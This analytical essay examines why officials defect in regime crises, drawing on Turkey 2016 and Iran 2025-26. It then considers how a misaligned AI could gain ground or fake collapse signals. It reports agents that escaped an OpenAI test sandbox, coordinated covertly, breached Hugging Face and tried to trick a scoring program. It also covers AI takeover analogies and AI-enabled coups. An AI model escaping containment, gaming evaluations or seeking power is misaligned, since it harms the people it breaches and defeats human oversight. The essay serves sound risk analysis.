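Suppose citizens think there is a 40% chance that their ruler is bad. Suppose also that protests would remove a ruler they knew to be bad half the time, and restore one they knew to be good half the time. The officer's post under the ruler is worth 80% of what a successful coup would bring him. The model then gives the ruler these chances of staying in power:

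| | No media freedom | Full media freedom |
|---|---|---|
| No officer can attempt a coup | 100% | 80% |
| An officer can attempt a coup | 10% | 60% |

If there is no threat of a coup, the ruler should keep the media quiet, because citizens who think he is probably good will not protest. If there is a threat, silent media leave citizens too unsure of him to defend him, and an officer attempts a coup. Free media show citizens that a good ruler is good, and the likely counter-protest deters the officer. A bad ruler is certain to lose power once free media expose him, but with silent media he would have kept it only one time in ten.

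In this example, a ruler who fears a coup still prefers quiet media if citizens think the chance that he is bad is below 30%. But if the officer knows whether the ruler is good or bad, citizens take a coup as bad news about the ruler and are less willing to defend him, so the ruler does best with full media freedom, however popular he is.

An official may therefore take a freer press as a sign that the government is losing control, when the government has allowed it because it fears its own generals more than protesters. But the ruler in the model commits himself in advance, whereas a real government can close a newspaper the day it publishes something damaging. Turkey does not fit the model neatly either. Erdoğan's government had put so much pressure on the press that Freedom House rated the press "Not Free" in 2014, and the broadcaster that helped him was one of the few independent ones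 left.

### When there is no single channel

In the revised edition of *Coup d'État*, Luttwak writes that plotters can no longer expect to gain much by seizing "the radio station", because even small countries may have a dozen broadcasters and people increasingly get their news from social media. In *Tweeting Turkey*, Tucker (2016) predicted after Turkey's failed coup that attempts would become rarer and fail more often, and that plotters would need more committed supporters before they started. Singh, in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, later counted six successful and three failed attempts in twelve months. Nine attempts, mostly in countries already prone to coups, are too few to settle the question, but there is no sign in them that plotters had lost the ability to win.

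Officials who follow many feeds can learn a fact sooner but be less sure that their colleagues know it. In the two-commander game, a commander loyal to the government joins a coup only if he thinks the other is more than 60% likely to join. If half the officers have seen an announcement, and nobody who missed it would join, he cannot put that chance above 50%, so he stays out however convincing he found the announcement.

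Several channels together can replace one national broadcast if people can tell that others have heard the same message. In Turkey, a single party office in Ankara reached 105,000 members by text message and social media within half an hour. Texts are private, but the imams of more than 80,000 mosques also called for resistance over loudspeakers, so people could tell that their neighbours heard the call too. According to The Nation's *Why Turkey’s Coup Failed*, every media group except the captured TRT kept broadcasting against the plotters, so it mattered less which channel an officer was watching.

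An official can learn more from agreement between outlets with different owners than from the number of posts. Three stations with their own reporters outside a general's headquarters are better evidence that he has changed sides than forty accounts sharing one clip, because the accounts all repeat a single report. During Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, Twitter users spread a rumour that Erdoğan was in a plane over Germany, asking for asylum. An officer who had read it could turn on CNN Türk after midnight and hear Erdoğan calling people into the streets.

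## Iran in 2025 and 2026: many signals, few defections

Between June 2025 and December 2026, Iranian officials lived through two wars, a collapsing currency, nationwide protests and the killing of Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader since 1989. Hardly any senior officials defected. The Washington Institute's *For Iranians to Rise Up, a Clear Path for Regime Defectors*, written in the spring of 2026, lists five reported high-level defections since the start of 2026.

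### Threats by telephone

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran. It quickly killed the chief of staff of the armed forces and the commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (the Guards), whose job is to protect the clerical government and which is separate from the regular army. *Israeli warning call to top Iranian general* (Strobel, Mekhennet and Torbati 2025, Washington Post) reports that Persian-speaking Israeli operatives began calling other senior officials on their mobile phones the same day.

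The Post obtained a recording of one call, in which the operative gave a general in the Guards 12 hours to escape with his wife and child and to send a video over Telegram disowning the government. One source estimated that more than 20 officials received threats. Some found a letter under the door, and operatives reached others through their spouses.

The general asked how to send the video, but it is unclear whether he made one. Soon afterwards, a source believed he was alive and still in Iran. Western security officials had seen no sign of defections among senior officers. The campaign may have succeeded without defections, since its aim, according to the Post's sources, was to confuse the leadership and frighten second-rank officers out of taking the dead men's jobs. One source claimed that the more serious candidates were already refusing promotion, but he was speaking for the side that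 made the calls.

The call gave the general strong evidence that Israel could kill him but much weaker evidence that the government would fall, since Israel could kill him whether or not the government fell. The operative also wrongly listed Ali Shamkhani, a former head of the Supreme National Security Council, among the dead. Iranian media reported days later that Shamkhani had survived.

A death threat makes staying less attractive. If the general has the police commander's payoffs and the threat takes 4 points off the value of staying, whoever wins, his break-even probability falls from 75% to 50%. But the video would prove his treason while the secret police could still reach him. If that doubles the penalty for a failed defection, from −10 to −20, his break-even probability rises to 69%. In the parts of the call that Strobel and colleagues quote, the caller does not offer him refuge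 abroad.

### The bazaar strike and the January killings

The rial lost about half its value in the six months after the June war. On 28 December 2025, as it sank to about 1.45 million to the dollar, merchants in Tehran's Grand Bazaar closed their shops because they could not be sure that a sale would bring in enough to replace the goods sold. *Iran's political deadlock* (Vatanka, 2026) reports that by the ninth day protests had spread to more than 70 cities and towns and security forces had killed nearly 20 people. Bazaar merchants had long been among Iran's most conservative groups, so by Lohmann's reasoning their strike was better evidence against the government than another march by its usual opponents.

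The government replaced the central bank governor and offered a small stipend to the poorest, but the crowds kept growing. The worst killing came on 8 and 9 January. Nobody has an independent count of the dead, partly because the authorities had shut down the internet. *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?*, published that month by the British defence institute RUSI, gave one estimate of more than 2,500 and another of 16,500. *The Islamic Republic is preparing for civil war to cling to power*, a December opinion article in the Jewish Chronicle, gives a figure as high as 40,000.

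The same article says that the authorities admitted losing control of Tehran, Mashhad and Shiraz for a time, and that the Guards had to send in infantry whose main job is to fight foreign armies. An official in Mashhad on 8 January could reasonably have thought that the government was finished, but the troops obeyed orders. RUSI found few credible signs of high-level defections. It also found little evidence that commanders had relied heavily on elite units, as they might have done if ordinary units were refusing orders. The regular army announced that it supported the government, which it had never done before during street protests.

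The government and its officials now knew that the soldiers would obey. By mid-January, any officials whom the crowds had convinced that collapse was more likely had good reason to think it less likely again.

### A dead leader and an unseen successor

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Khamenei. That day President Donald Trump promised Guards, soldiers and police "total immunity" if they laid down their weapons and "certain death" if they did not. Just after midnight on 9 March, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, announced that it had picked Khamenei's son Mojtaba. According to CNN's *Iran names slain supreme leader’s son as successor* (2026), the president, parliament and the Guards then publicly pledged allegiance. Refusing would have been dangerous, so the pledges were weak evidence of what anybody believed,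 but they showed every official that no major institution had held back.

Iran also had successors for its dead commanders. The Washington Institute says that after the June war, the country had four layers of active and retired senior officers ready to fill vacancies.

*How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that Mojtaba Khamenei missed the main funeral ceremonies for his father in July and did not send even a written message. Maduro had looked weak in 2019 after half a day off the air. Mojtaba was still out of sight in December, but his absence may have done less damage because he was not governing alone. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) describes a group of military, clerical and civilian figures who had made the decisions since his father's death.

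Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil, on 2 March. A ceasefire took hold on 8 April, according to Eurasia Review's *Will The Iranian Regime Survive?*, but it did not settle the war. The American blockade of Iranian ports began on 13 April, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iranian commander says military plans to break US blockade under consideration*. The Americans lifted it for about a month under a deal that failed.

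By early December consumer prices were 85.8% higher than a year before, and a dollar cost three million rials, about twice the rate when the bazaar closed, according to AFP's *‘Break the blockade’*. In an interview for *Iran more likely to escalate than collapse under mounting pressure* (Weiss, 2026), the Israeli researcher Danny Citrinowicz saw signs of food shortages, "perhaps for the first time". On 4 December, CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that Iran refused to reopen the strait until its seven conditions were met, and that Trump thought new Israeli strikes would "make sense". The government was still in power, and as far as outsiders knew, no senior commander had openly broken with it.

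### What officials saw and what they only heard

Unlike Najibullah, Iran's leaders had no foreign patron to lose. Vatanka writes that Russia and China offered no meaningful support in June 2025, and Ynet's *Bombs will not break Iran* notes that Iran had no patron able to intervene militarily. The lack of a rescue therefore told little to officials who had never counted on one. Supplies still arrived from abroad, and Reuters' *How Iran’s hidden web of military agencies is slipping hardware* (2026) traced at least $2 billion in military imports since January 2025, much of it recorded as coming from China, Russia and Germany.

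A record of nearly $15 billion in capital left Iran in the six months from 21 March 2025, more than offsetting an $11 billion trade surplus, according to central bank data in *Money is leaving Iran faster as oil income falls and uncertainty mounts* (Khatinoglu, 2026). But the article appeared in February 2026, and the period it covers had ended the previous September. The total also does not show whose money it was, and a merchant protecting his savings from inflation may have no opinion about who will govern. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Iran's leaders were "wiring money out of the country like crazy". That would have been much better evidence, but he gave no details.

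During the war, late salaries disrupted some deployments, according to the Washington Institute. Some officers reportedly abandoned their barracks, and others deserted missile units and the Basij, the Guards' militia. Reports of children at checkpoints suggest that adults were staying away. These men weakened the government by going home but did not bring their units over to another side.

State media stayed loyal. Israel had bombed a state media building in Tehran in June 2025, but within hours of Mojtaba's appointment state media released a four-minute film about his life. Vatanka notes that the government had more than quadrupled state television's budget in under three years while cutting support for households.

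Protesters had filled the streets before the 2026 war, but government supporters filled them once it began. According to Asadzade (2026), in *Why the Islamic Republic Still Stands*, government supporters rallied daily from the first day of the war, and some women without headscarves joined them, including one whom security forces had beaten at earlier protests. The Washington Institute describes late-night rallies, often with guns on display, that were partly meant to keep the government's opponents at home.

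The evidence for the sixth cue, defection by colleagues, consisted mostly of claims. In March 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, spoke of "widespread desertions", Trump of "a lot of military defections" and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, of "some defections". Their governments were at war with Iran and had a reason to make its generals think others were leaving. The Washington Institute could not verify the American claims and thought they probably described low-level shirking and desertion.

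Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last Shah, said in January that more than 100,000 people in the security forces and ministries had signed up as defectors, using a QR code he had advertised since the June war. Signing up shows much less commitment than leaving a post. One person could sign up several times, and an intelligence officer might sign up to see what happened. The Washington Institute's author knew of no officials, American or otherwise, who had offered to vet the names.

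In September Pahlavi said that officials were quietly withholding cooperation while keeping their jobs. The Levant Files' *Pahlavi’s “Quiet Defections” Claim Looks More Like Psychological Warfare Than News* (2026) accepts that this is possible but objects that the claim would fit almost any situation. If secret defectors are expected to do nothing visible, a week without open defections is no evidence for or against their existence.

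Other reports were about what leaders might do next. In January The Times, citing an intelligence report, described a plan for Khamenei to flee the country with his family, according to a later report by the Kyrgyz news site 24.kg. He was still in Iran when the strikes killed him seven weeks later. In August, Stevenson (2026) wrote in *The Coup Clock Is Ticking in Tehran* that rumours in the capital had reached "fever pitch", but no coup had followed by early December.

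### Analysts who expected a collapse

Jack Goldstone, a scholar of revolutions, lists five conditions for a revolution: a fiscal crisis, divided elites, a diverse opposition, a convincing narrative of resistance and a favourable international environment. Around the height of the January protests, he judged that the Islamic Republic was closer than ever to meeting all five, and that the main obstacle was the loyalty of its security forces. By late March, he thought the war had united political and military leaders more closely than at any time in about a dozen years (Freiberg 2026, *Iran’s regime was teetering. This war could be keeping it from collapse*).

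Goldstone did not conclude that he had misread January. He said that without the war another uprising would probably have brought revolution "within a matter of months", though nobody can test that now. He had also seen signs of divided elites in officials' calls for reform and talks with Washington, but these were weaker signs than they seemed, because officials who argue over policy may still agree to shoot protesters.

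On 6 January, before the worst killings, Vatanka wrote that change looked inevitable, but he thought a harder regime with more power for the Guards was in some ways more plausible than collapse. By March, Goldstone was describing something like it, a "hardline military government". That month, the analyst Ray Takeyh told Freiberg that regime change was still unlikely but more likely than before the war.

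In Raufoglu's interview *The Islamic Republic Is Weaker Than It Wants The World To Believe*, the researcher Zineb Riboua takes growing repression as a sign of weakness, but secure leaders also have reasons to repress. RUSI's *The Real Test for Iran Comes After the War* warns against the opposite error of taking survival under bombing as proof that the regime will last, because the cost of rebuilding may strain the patronage that holds it together.

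### Why officials stayed

Any explanation has to cover three different periods. Iran was under attack in June 2025 but had no mass protests. Mass protests came in January 2026, when no one was bombing the country. Since February it has faced war and a blockade.

Rallying against a foreign enemy fits the first and third periods best. In January the foreign attack was only a threat, but officials may have felt attacked already because the government described the protests as a continuation of the June war. President Masoud Pezeshkian blamed "the same people that struck this country", and Mike Pompeo, a former US secretary of state, had publicly wished a happy new year to the Mossad agents walking beside the protesters. The Jewish Chronicle's article denies that Iranians rallied and attributes the quiet streets to coercion. That could be true of the public even if the elite united.

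Shared guilt for the January 2026 killings cannot explain loyalty in June 2025, because the killings came later, though earlier crackdowns may have played a part. Guilt is a more plausible explanation for 2026, when many more commanders were in the police commander's position. In Freiberg's article, Vatanka calls the Guards' commanders "too tainted" by repression to lead a transition. But the regular army also stayed loyal, although guilt should bind it less tightly than the Guards and some analysts expected it to side with the people. The killings also pushed some officials out. Two diplomats defected afterwards, the chargé d'affaires in Austria and a senior official at the mission to the United Nations in Geneva.

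The Guards' business interests, which RUSI says run from construction and energy to smuggling, give their officers something to defend in all three periods. If money were the main reason they stay loyal, their loyalty should weaken as the blockade continues. So far there are only reports of quarrels, including the Jewish Chronicle article's account of infighting over money. Shortages may help the Guards for a while, because smugglers can charge more when the ports are shut.

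Politicians quarrelled openly too. In June 2026 hardliners demonstrated against a proposed peace deal and shouted "Death to dishonourable Araghchi, the infiltrator" at the foreign minister, according to Iran Herald's *Dozens demonstrate against peace deal with US outside Iran foreign ministry*. They wanted to change who ran the system and had no reason to defect from it.

Another obstacle to defection is that, since June 2025, a general who is discreetly approached has had to consider that the approach may come from Israel, the opposition or his own side's counter-intelligence. Hamidi (2026), in *IRGC Commander Admits Deep Infiltration Across Iran's Regime*, reported in November that a Guards commander had described infiltration of the Guards and the Intelligence Ministry, though the article appeared on an exile opposition site.

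Journalists at the German broadcaster DW had the same problem when a former special forces commander, whom they call Omid, contacted them in early 2026. They wondered whether Iran had sent him to discredit them, as La Opinión's *Irán* (2026) recounts, and spent months checking his documents and photographs before they trusted him. A general deciding whether to confide in a colleague rarely has that long. Fear of infiltration is consistent with the few defections in all three periods, but its effect is hard to test, because a spy service that frightens most officials may also give a few of them a way out.

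### Nowhere to go

The lack of a safe exit also fits all three periods, and unlike the other explanations, it helps explain who did leave. Four of the five high-level defectors were diplomats, and the two who left in January held posts in Europe, so they could defect without escaping from Iran. In Fakti's *The Ayatollahs People*, Omid says that the state took officers' passports and that he could not travel or even attend a wedding freely. The pattern may partly reflect which defections become known, since outsiders hear about the ones in the West.

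Trump offered immunity, but in an air war there were no American troops in Tehran to whom an officer could surrender. According to the Washington Institute, neither the United States nor Israel publicly offered defectors money, a place to go or a guarantee that they would not be tried, and Trump gave senior clerics no reason to think they would be better off defecting. The CIA invited Iranians to contact it through social media while their internet was shut down. Officers also had the example of Iraq, where a purge of the ruling party after the 2003 invasion led some of Saddam Hussein's officers to join the insurgency.

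In the early 2000s the CIA offered Iranian nuclear scientists a way out and persuaded several to defect. Exile was not completely safe, however. In 2021 authorities charged three people with trying to kill an Iranian defector and his spouse in Maryland.

If a foreign state guaranteed the police commander a modest life abroad, worth −2 to him whoever won, his break-even probability of collapse would fall from 75% to 33%. If the January crowds had raised his estimate of collapse from 20% to 50%, he would have left with the guarantee and stayed without it. Iranian officials could see so much bad news and stay because signals change an official's estimate of the chance of collapse, but his exit options determine how high that estimate has to be before he acts on it.

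Refuge abroad is less useful to those who want the government to fall because a general who flies to Europe takes his knowledge but leaves his division behind, and his deputy can take command the same day. Immunity inside the country might persuade fewer officers to defect, but those who did could bring their troops.

### What outsiders cannot count

There is little public information about officials who have privately given up on the government. Hossein Arab (2026), in a Persian-language essay on how the Islamic Republic has survived, distinguishes the cohesion of the security forces from their will to defend the government. Outsiders can observe cohesion because units hold their posts and carry out orders, but will is harder to observe, since a well-organised force can still refuse to make any sacrifice for its rulers.

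A count of public defections would have missed Omid and the second high-ranking defector who confirmed details of his account to DW. The total number of such men is unknown and could be two or two thousand. Under Kuran's theory, hidden opponents have strong reasons to behave like loyalists, and officials who have never been asked to do something they would refuse may not know their own limits.

The Jewish Chronicle's article predicts that memorial services in January 2027, on the first anniversary of the killings, will set off new protests. It argues that the Guards could not easily move their infantry back to the cities, because they need it in case the United States and Israel attack again. Citrinowicz expects no protests while the military threat lasts.

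## Signals a misaligned AI could send by gaining real ground

Officials in Tehran knew who wanted to replace their government, even when they could not tell which reports of defections were true. If the challenger were a misaligned AI, officials would first have to decide whether it was a contender for power. Nobody has documented a case in which officials changed sides because they expected a misaligned AI to win, so any account of how that could happen has to be inferred from crises between humans and from the few times AI systems have escaped their operators' control.

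Signs that an AI was winning might be forged, but they might also reflect real losses, since an AI system could gain control of companies or computer networks that a government depends on.

### Four premises

An official might change sides because of an AI's gains if four things were true:

- Officials back the side they expect to win.
- They come to see the AI, or people acting for it, as a side they can join.
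- The AI can change what they observe about who is winning.
- They expect it to reward them, or at least to spare them.

If each premise were 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be only 24%. But they do not have to hold for every official. In the stalled chain of ten, one who believed a false report was enough to restart the defections.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that officials back the expected winner. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said they had done so. Iran is the main evidence against it, since officials there saw one bad sign after another and stayed. Many people would also feel guiltier about helping a machine govern than about joining a rival general. Like loyalty to the old government, that guilt would raise an official's break-even probability, but nobody has measured how strong it would be. An official who thought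 he was joining a human politician would not feel that guilt.

It is harder to see how anyone would join an AI. Defectors can contact a rebel general at his headquarters, and he can give them posts. An AI may run as thousands of copies on computers that a company owns and can switch off, and one copy may be unable to commit the others to a bargain. The AI would most likely work through a human intermediary, such as a company director or a general who relies on it for advice. Officials would then be joining a person they knew, and might never learn how many of his decisions the AI was making.

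An AI could also have good reason to hide its gains. Coup plotters announce victory early because they need other officers to join them immediately, but an AI that did so would warn the people who could shut it down. Visible gains may therefore come from a clumsy system or from one so far ahead that it no longer has to hide, and an official would have trouble telling which.

The expected reward is probably the weakest premise. A junta needs people to run the ministries, but an AI that could do their work would have little use for them once it had won. Suppose the deputy minister thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI would keep its promise, and that a betrayal would be as bad for her as staying with a government that falls. Her average payoff for defecting to the winner drops from +3 to −3.5, and the probability of collapse at which defecting breaks even rises from 48% to 65%. If she is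 sure the AI would betray her, defecting isn't worthwhile at any probability of collapse. Payment in advance would reassure her more than a promise, because she would already have the money.

### Counterparts of the six cues

An AI could actually bring about a counterpart to each of the six cues that officials read in a regime crisis. Each counterpart also has an ordinary explanation.

| Cue | Counterpart when an AI gains ground | Ordinary explanation |
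|---|---|---|
| A patron withdraws | A government or cloud provider stops trying to contain the AI | It judged the AI safe, or wanted to keep a customer |
| Capital flight | Investors move money into firms the AI runs | The firms are profitable |
| Unpaid salaries | Payment systems stop, and wages do not arrive | A software fault |
| Crowds | Very large numbers of people rely on the AI or openly support it | The AI is convenient |
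| Colleagues defect | Officials hand their decisions over to the AI | They have too much work |
| State media waver | Platforms stop publishing reports against the AI | They fear lawsuits, or readers have lost interest |

Most governments would depend on outsiders to contain a powerful AI, because the computers it runs on are often in another country. Cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, could cut it off, and a minister in a small state could only ask them to. If a provider that had been trying to contain the AI gave up, she would lose some protection, much as Marcos's officers did when American support ended. She would learn most by finding out whether the provider gave up because it could not stop the AI or because stopping it cost too much.

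Investment in AI companies is a poor guide, since investors may care only about the products. The Egyptian study suggests that officials would do better to check whether firms that depend on the government's favour lose value, relative to other firms, on the same days that the AI's firms gain.

A payment failure shows that the government cannot keep a system running, but not that anyone else controls it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers and disrupted banks, hospitals and airlines, though nobody was trying to seize power. If payments continued to some units but not others, against the finance ministry's instructions, that would be much stronger evidence that someone else controlled the system, because accidents rarely produce that pattern.

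People who use an AI to fill in their tax forms take none of the risks that the Leipzig marchers took, so their number is weak evidence of whom they want to govern. Their reliance can still weaken the government, because ministers will hesitate to switch the AI off if that would also stop hospitals and payrolls, whatever the users think of the AI.

Officials who delegate decisions are similarly hard to interpret. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named a virtual assistant called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement, and nobody took this for a defection. A general who defects bets his career on who will win. An overworked official who signs whatever the software drafts makes no such bet, yet he may, without noticing, have given away more real control than the general.

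A platform's silence is also less public than a broadcast. Everyone in a ministry can see a new face on the evening news, but few will notice that an article never appeared, and none can be sure that others noticed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of AI systems gaining access that nobody had given them took place in July 2026. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. It meant to keep the test environment separate from the internet, but the agents got out. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

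METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files over a message board they had improvised. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined quickly once others had shown a way in, although their recorded reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

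An official could reasonably infer that large numbers of agents can organise themselves within days for a purpose nobody assigned, and that a leading developer may be slow to notice. OpenAI's report says that on 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to the agents' tests and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this kind of lapse among several that came before the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data, received an alert about its agents on 19 July, and found the connection on 20 July.

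The agents wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Many had impossible tasks, because the test's designers had included software that could not be broken into in the required way. METR found that the agents had also misunderstood the test. They believed the program would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had set up no such check, and they could have passed by submitting answers they already had. They were not trying to govern anything, and they made no political demands and offered no official a bargain.

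The figure of 700 also overstates the evidence. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model, and the rest ran on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Seven hundred officers who defect have each weighed the risk for themselves, whereas copies of one model, trained the same way and reading the same messages, are more like the three colleagues who heard about the banker's family from the same driver. At least one agent refused, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a forum version of the investigation, quotes reasoning in which it judged the activity malicious.

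None of the six cues appeared. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or products, so nobody went unpaid. The organisations in the patron's role did resist, but late. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, and OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model by 25 July. But most of the agents had already stopped at about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs but does not know why, so an official cannot credit the defenders with the whole recovery.

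The investigation's scope did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is what an official would most want to know. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the review covered events only up to 13 July, though agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators had six days and more than a thousand very long records, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Some of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them about the agents' behaviour.

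### Small forces that found allies

If an AI did set out to take power, it might start with very little. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo draws on the Spanish conquests of the sixteenth century. When Hernán Cortés made his final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Kokotajlo attributes their success to better technology and skilful diplomacy. He suggests that an AI takeover might look like a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers who end up as the real rulers.

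The Mexican case only partly supports the idea that people join the likely winner. Cortés launched his general uprising from Tlaxcala, where he took shelter after the Aztecs had driven him out of their capital with heavy losses. The Tlaxcalans backed him despite this defeat. They had their own quarrel with the Aztecs and were already thinking of rebelling, and they knew how dangerous the Spaniards were from fighting them in 1519. Other cities stayed loyal or neutral, and some joined Cortés and later left him. The Spaniards' strength seems to have mattered most to people who already wanted the government gone.

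The allies lost their reward when the Spaniards broke their treaties and took control of the whole region. Mir Jafar did little better in Bengal. He commanded much of the ruler's army at the Battle of Plassey in 1757 and held it back in return for the East India Company's support. The Company made him ruler, then removed him three years later when he could not meet its demands for money.

Kokotajlo's critics reply that the conquistadors won mainly because of smallpox and other diseases. He answers that disease did not help the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean at about the same time. Even if the critics are right, a challenger who wins only when the state is already in chaos is still a threat in a regime crisis.

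His claim that few such expeditions failed is more doubtful. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. A chief who had joined Narváez because a small band of Spaniards had conquered Mexico would have backed the losing side.

### Coups that rely on AI

A human plotter might use an AI to seize power for himself. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove an old obstacle to this, a ruler's need for many people to cooperate. They worry most about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable systems.

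Their argument implies that defections would matter less. If AI systems could do half the work of each of the ten officials in the earlier example, each defection might add only 5 points to the chance of collapse instead of 10. The deputy minister would then wait for eight colleagues to leave instead of four, and the police commander would never leave, because the chance would reach only 60% even if all ten had gone. A colleague's defection would also be weaker evidence that the government was finished. Signals to elites therefore matter most in a middle period, when an AI is strong enough to affect who wins but still needs people's cooperation.

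The people around a plotter who relied on AI could not easily tell whether he controlled it. A reader of the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to keep it in check. But a plotter who expected this might hold back. An official who joined him would still be betting both that he would win and that he would remain in charge afterwards.

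### No earlier victories to compare

Officials can compare a mutiny or a coup attempt with hundreds of earlier ones, but there is no record of AIs taking power. Nobody can therefore say how strongly an event like the Hugging Face attack indicates that an AI is on its way to power.

Suppose two officials each put the chance that an AI will eventually displace their government at 5%, and then learn that an AI has been caught in a break-in. The first thinks such a break-in would happen in 90% of the scenarios where an AI wins and 30% of the others, so she raises her estimate to 14%. The second thinks an AI capable of winning would not let itself be caught so early. He expects such a break-in in 20% of the scenarios where an AI wins and 40% of the others, so he lowers his estimate to 3%. No past case can settle which of them is right.

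Experts were similarly divided. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot, and perhaps the last. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The programmer Simon Willison describes it as an accident in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). These views are compatible, because an attack without hostile intent can still show what a hostile system could do. But a minister who read only one of them would probably either panic or forget about the incident.

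This disagreement also makes it harder for officials to act together. In Madagascar, officers could guess how their colleagues would interpret CAPSAT's mutiny because they all remembered the previous one. With an AI, officials might all see the same event but not know how their colleagues would interpret it. Most would probably wait, so the first serious case could pass without any defections. After one AI victory, even over a small state, officials elsewhere might react much too quickly to anything similar.

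The challenger may learn faster than the officials. Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done in Mexico. The Inca emperor had no such example to warn him, and his side did not expect Pizarro to dare to kidnap him. AI agents can leave lessons for one another in files. OpenAI reports that on 19 July 2026, agents running on a different model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of one of the company's internal servers.

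## Signals a misaligned AI could fake

A misaligned AI could send officials false evidence that their government was about to fall, even if it controlled none of the systems the government depends on. Nobody has documented a misaligned AI faking a regime crisis, but people have already used AI to imitate most of the cues that officials rely on during one. The results give some idea of what a misaligned AI could achieve.

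Fakes differ in how much truth they contain. Some show an event that never happened, such as a coup in a country where no troops have moved. Others give a real event the wrong date or place, such as by presenting last year's crowd in a foreign capital as tonight's crowd at home. Still others make a real, ongoing event look larger or more decisive than it is.

An invented coup is easy to refute, because the president can appear on television. Crowd footage from another time or place can mislead people until somebody finds the original. Exaggeration is harder to expose, because an official who checks will learn that there was a protest or an explosion, and may then trust the rest of the report.

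### PRISONBREAK

The best-documented campaign of this kind, which the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab called PRISONBREAK, urged Iranians on X to overthrow their government. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) examined 53 accounts with invented owners. Nearly all were created in 2023, but 99.5% of their posts came after January 2025, mostly during office hours in the Middle East. About half had registered with the same obscure email domain.

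The operators were busiest in June 2025, when Israel bombed Iran for twelve days. On the first day, at least nine posts showed what they claimed were burning military vehicles and other signs of disorder, which Citizen Lab could not verify. Later posts imitated particular cues:

| Date | What the posts showed or claimed | Cue | What Citizen Lab found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | People queuing and starting to riot at cash machines | Capital flight | A body in one video blurs and changes shape, a sign of AI |
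| 16 June | A BBC Persian report that 90 members of the regime had fled | Defections | The BBC never published it |
| 20–22 June | Residents shouting "Death to Khamenei" from home at 8 p.m. | Crowds | Some of the sound came from other recordings |
| Late June | A BBC Persian video suggesting that Iran's allies had abandoned it | Patron withdrawal | The BBC did not make it |
| 24 June | Iranians complaining that their salaries had not arrived | Unpaid salaries | The people complaining did not exist |

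The operators said that the BBC had deleted the report of the 90 officials within five minutes, so an official who searched for it and found nothing could not tell whether it had been forged or deleted. Two forged headlines attributed to Afkar News, an Iranian news site, came closest to imitating wavering state media. One announced the fall of the Guards' security headquarters in Tehran, and the other asked Khamenei why he had been silent.

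Between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. on 23 June, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where the government holds many political prisoners. At 12:05 one of the accounts posted a fake video, made to look like security camera footage, of the prison gate exploding. The first genuine video of the aftermath that Citizen Lab could find on X appeared a minute later. The New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD all used or mentioned the fake, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025), and Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, posted it too. The outlets later deleted it.

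DW found a 2023 photograph of the gate with the same missing tiles and bare shrubs as the video, although the shrubs there have leaves in June. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, pointed out inconsistencies in the video the day after the strike, and DW published its findings three days later. Checking took longer than usual because the attack was real and had damaged the main entrance, so a journalist who confirmed that Israel had hit the prison had confirmed nearly everything the video showed.

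The video also suggested that the strike was meant to open the prison. In *Iran-Israel AI war propaganda is a warning to the world*, Alimardani and Gregory describe a message that the human rights group WITNESS received that day with footage filmed from a nearby apartment: "They are trying to open Evin." From 12:36 the PRISONBREAK accounts told people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates, and said the area was safe. Iranian authorities later said the strikes had killed 80 people.

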